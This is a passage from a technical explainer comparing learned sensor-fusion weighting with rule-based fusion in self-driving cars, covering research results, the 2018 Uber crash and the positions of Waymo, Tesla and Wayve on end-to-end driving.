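|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Learned, with attention | 67.3 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 65.7 |
| Ranked by actual error | 73.0 | 81.6 | 72.9 | 65.7 |

The learned gate has the best usable score, but only with three branches. With one or five, the rule scores 7 to 10 points better. Malawade and colleagues recommend three branches, partly because a single branch leaves no backup if its sensor fails.

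Part of the learned gate's lead comes from how the boxes are merged. The table uses the merging method that suited each gate best. If both gates use the method that suited the rule best, the lead with three branches shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.1. The test set was also small. Every published figure for how often a gate chose a branch is a multiple of 1/151, which suggests about 151 test frames.

With one branch, the rule even gives a higher mAP than ranking by actual error. The branch with the lowest error evidently doesn't always give the best mAP, so the learned gates were trained towards a slightly wrong target.

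The rule had its own advantage because it took the context from the dataset's labels. A car would have to get the context from a weather service and a map. Neither would show mud on a lens, whereas a learned gate at least receives data from the muddy camera.

Two later systems continued this work. In *EcoFusion* (2022), a learned gate again beat one based on expert knowledge, and the system scored 84.3, compared with 80.3 for early fusion and 78.0 for late fusion. *CARMA* (2023) switches between branches mainly to reduce energy use, which it cuts by more than 73%. In snow it runs only camera branches, although one of the examples in *HydraFusion* is a snow-covered camera lens. Its detection held up in those tests, but a gate that must save energy may switch off the sensor that would have revealed a fault.

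### Learned weights within fixed bounds

A network can also choose the weights while a formula limits what they can do. Schmidt, Stumpp and colleagues, in *Deep Sensor Fusion with Constraint Safety Bounds for High Precision Localization*, did this at the Technical University of Munich and BMW. Their system estimates the car's own position and doesn't detect objects. It combines estimates from GPS, from wheel and motion sensors, and from matching camera and radar data to a map:

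z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

A small network computes the weights from the driving situation, including speed, acceleration and the number of lanes. Softmax then makes every weight positive and the sum equal to 1, so the fused value is a weighted average that lies between the smallest and largest estimates. If three estimates put the car 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 metres from the lane edge, the fused value lies between 1.2 and 1.5 metres, even if the network chooses poor weights. A second version adds a learned correction, which widens this range by a fixed margin.

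The guarantee holds for any input, including situations that never occurred in training, so it limits the error a bad network can cause. But it only keeps the result between the estimates. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each estimate already meets safety requirements, and they explicitly exclude sensor failure. In the earlier example, where the camera puts a car at 40 metres and a failed LiDAR reports 0, the bound permits any result from 0 to 40. A validity check before the weighting would remove the zero and leave 40. If both sensors err in the same direction, the true distance lies outside the bound.

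Schmidt and colleagues tested the correction on 11 kilometres of German motorway. Along the direction of travel, the version with the correction had a lower error than all the alternatives, including a Kalman filter and networks without bounds. Several methods without bounds were more accurate sideways, so the guarantee probably reduces accuracy in that direction. In one recording, the network sensibly gave GPS less weight during strong acceleration. It received no weather data, because the weather hardly changed during the drives.

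### Rules mined from disagreement

Cao and colleagues, who recorded which objects a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each found, went on to search those records for rules. They obtained 247. According to one of them, if a traffic cone is close to the car but has very few LiDAR returns, only the camera detector finds it. This holds in about two thirds of such cases, nearly eight times the rate for all objects. They condensed the rules into a short table:

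| Condition | Sensor to trust | How often the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cone or pedestrian with fewer than 5 returns | Camera | 54–67% |
| Any object beyond 50 m with fewer than 5 returns | Neither | 91% |
| Large object beyond 50 m with 5 to 20 returns | LiDAR | 58% |
| Car within 30 m with at least 50 returns | Both | 89% |

The share of objects that only the camera detector found was highest between 10 and 30 metres, even though this range is usually left to LiDAR. The share also depended strongly on the type of object, at 16.8% for cones and 2.9% for trucks. LiDAR's advantage was nearly three times as large behind the car as in front of it.

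The rules need the class of an object, which a fusion network doesn't have until it has detected the object. Cao and colleagues therefore also built a reliability map. For every BEV cell, it gives the share of objects that each sensor is likely to find, S_C for the camera and S_L for the LiDAR, based on distance, direction and the density of LiDAR returns. An added layer then weights the features of each sensor in proportion to

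e^a × S^λ

where a is a score that the layer computes from the sensor's features and λ is a learned number that sets the influence of the map. If both scores are equal, λ is 1, S_C is 0.4 and S_L is 0.8, the camera gets a third of the weight and the LiDAR two thirds.

The map raised mAP by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. GAFusion gained 0.1 points, which could be chance. Cao and colleagues point out that detectors with more adaptive fusion gained less, presumably because they had already learned some of what the map contains.

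Control experiments on BEVFusion separate the map's effect from that of the extra training. The same training without the map added 0.3 points, and a random map lowered the score by 0.2. Using the map values directly as weights, without the learned scores, added 0.7 points. The map values, which a person can inspect, were therefore enough to produce most of the gain.

An auditor can look up S_C and S_L for any cell before the car drives, but the final weight also depends on the learned scores. When λ is 1, a difference of 0.7 between the two learned scores is enough to cancel a twofold difference in reliability.

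The gains are also weak evidence about faults, since all these tests used undamaged recordings. The records don't include weather or lighting, and they count missed objects but not false detections. If the LiDAR failed, the density of returns would drop to zero and the map would presumably favour the cameras, but an unprotected BEVFusion would still fail, as it did in the earlier tests. Cao and colleagues advise using the camera rules as a mild preference, not as a hard switch.

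### Faults, proof and upkeep

How a learned gate or a rule responds to faults that nobody planned for may matter more than its average accuracy. The router in MoME hardly reacted to simulated fog, and TrustGate can't respond to a frozen LiDAR, a fault that a simple comparison of frames catches. Rules have gaps too. For example, a rule that counts LiDAR returns can miss fog, because false points from the fog can keep the count high. But engineers can work out a rule's gaps from its inputs, while they have to search for a network's gaps by experiment.

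The case for learned weights is strongest when damage is gradual and local. A rule with a 70% threshold treats a sector with 69% of its expected returns differently from one with 71%, though the data are practically the same. A learned weight can change smoothly and vary from cell to cell. Zhang and colleagues removed LiDAR returns from regions around objects at three levels of severity. The unprotected BEVFusion-MIT scored 62.8, 57.6 and 50.9, while Grace-BEV scored 66.7, 63.9 and 59.8, so its lead grew with the damage. They didn't test a rule in this experiment, and one that kept a separate state for each sector might achieve part of the same gain.

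Rules are much easier to prove correct than learned gates. Eight tests covered every transition in the rule set described earlier. They show that the car slows down when the share of returns falls below 70%, but not that 70% is a safe limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one dangerous fault in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, whether the system uses a learned gate or a rule with a threshold.

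A fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of readable rules that were badly chosen. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left.

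IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes two of the rules. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object and discarded her earlier path, so it couldn't predict a collision. A rule called action suppression, meant to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, then delayed braking for one second. Braking at 5 m/s² for 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by 6 m/s, but braking for the remaining 0.2 seconds could have reduced it by only 1 m/s.

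Investigators could name the rules that failed, which would have been harder if one network had produced the steering and braking. But readable rules did not protect the pedestrian, because nobody had corrected them before the drive. Engineers can also partly examine a learned gate after a crash. If the car stored its raw sensor data, they can run the network again with a different weight and find out whether it would have detected the object. This shows them what the weight did, though usually not why training produced it.

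Rules also depend on the software detecting the conditions that trigger them, and NHTSA's Tesla inquiry is about this kind of detection. Even a perfect rule for slowing down in poor visibility has no effect if the software never detects that visibility is poor.

Easier maintenance is the strongest practical argument for learned weighting. Rules for three sensors with three states each have to cover 27 combinations, and a fourth sensor raises that to 81. Engineers can add a sensor to a network by retraining it, but retraining can change the network's behaviour in any situation, so they have to repeat all their tests. A change to one rule usually affects fewer cases.

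### What developers argue

The companies that build these systems disagree on the broader question of whether one network should handle everything from sensor data to steering, an approach called end-to-end driving. Sensor weighting is then one of many computations hidden inside the network.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against relying on such a network alone, because engineers can't easily understand how it reaches a decision. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote the post, as saying that purely end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety bar. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's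 long head start.

The same post calls a system of many small modules unmaintainable and describes human assumptions as brittle, so this is not a defence of hand-written rules in general. The validation layer itself uses AI. According to Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025), its main model can also be trained end to end while producing explicit descriptions of objects and roads. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes the same point in its title. When depth data is missing, a check on the planned path can't reject a path through a black car that no sensor has detected.

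In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, argues for end-to-end driving on the grounds that driving is full of small value judgements that nobody can write down. His example is a large puddle. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, but Tesla's network went around it because the road ahead was clearly empty. He adds that fixed interfaces between modules discard information, including information about errors, and that fixing one module tends to break something else.

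Elluswamy answers the black-box objection by arguing that the network can produce extra outputs, such as detected vehicles and road boundaries, that help engineers trace mistakes. This helps, but the network may detect an obstacle correctly and still steer as if it weren't there. His cars also carry two computers that check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but if both computers run copies of the same network on the same obscured images, they will probably make the same mistake.

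Wayve, a London company, is more relevant to fusion than Tesla because its end-to-end system works with many kinds of sensor, while Tesla uses only cameras. In a Reuters report of 1 July 2026, Shirouzu quotes Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, as saying that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unforeseen situations. A combination of sensor faults that no rule covers would be such a situation. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the most advanced but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions.

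None of these companies has published a test comparing learned weighting with rules on the same car with the same sensor fault. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop, but that he wouldn't call either approach safer.
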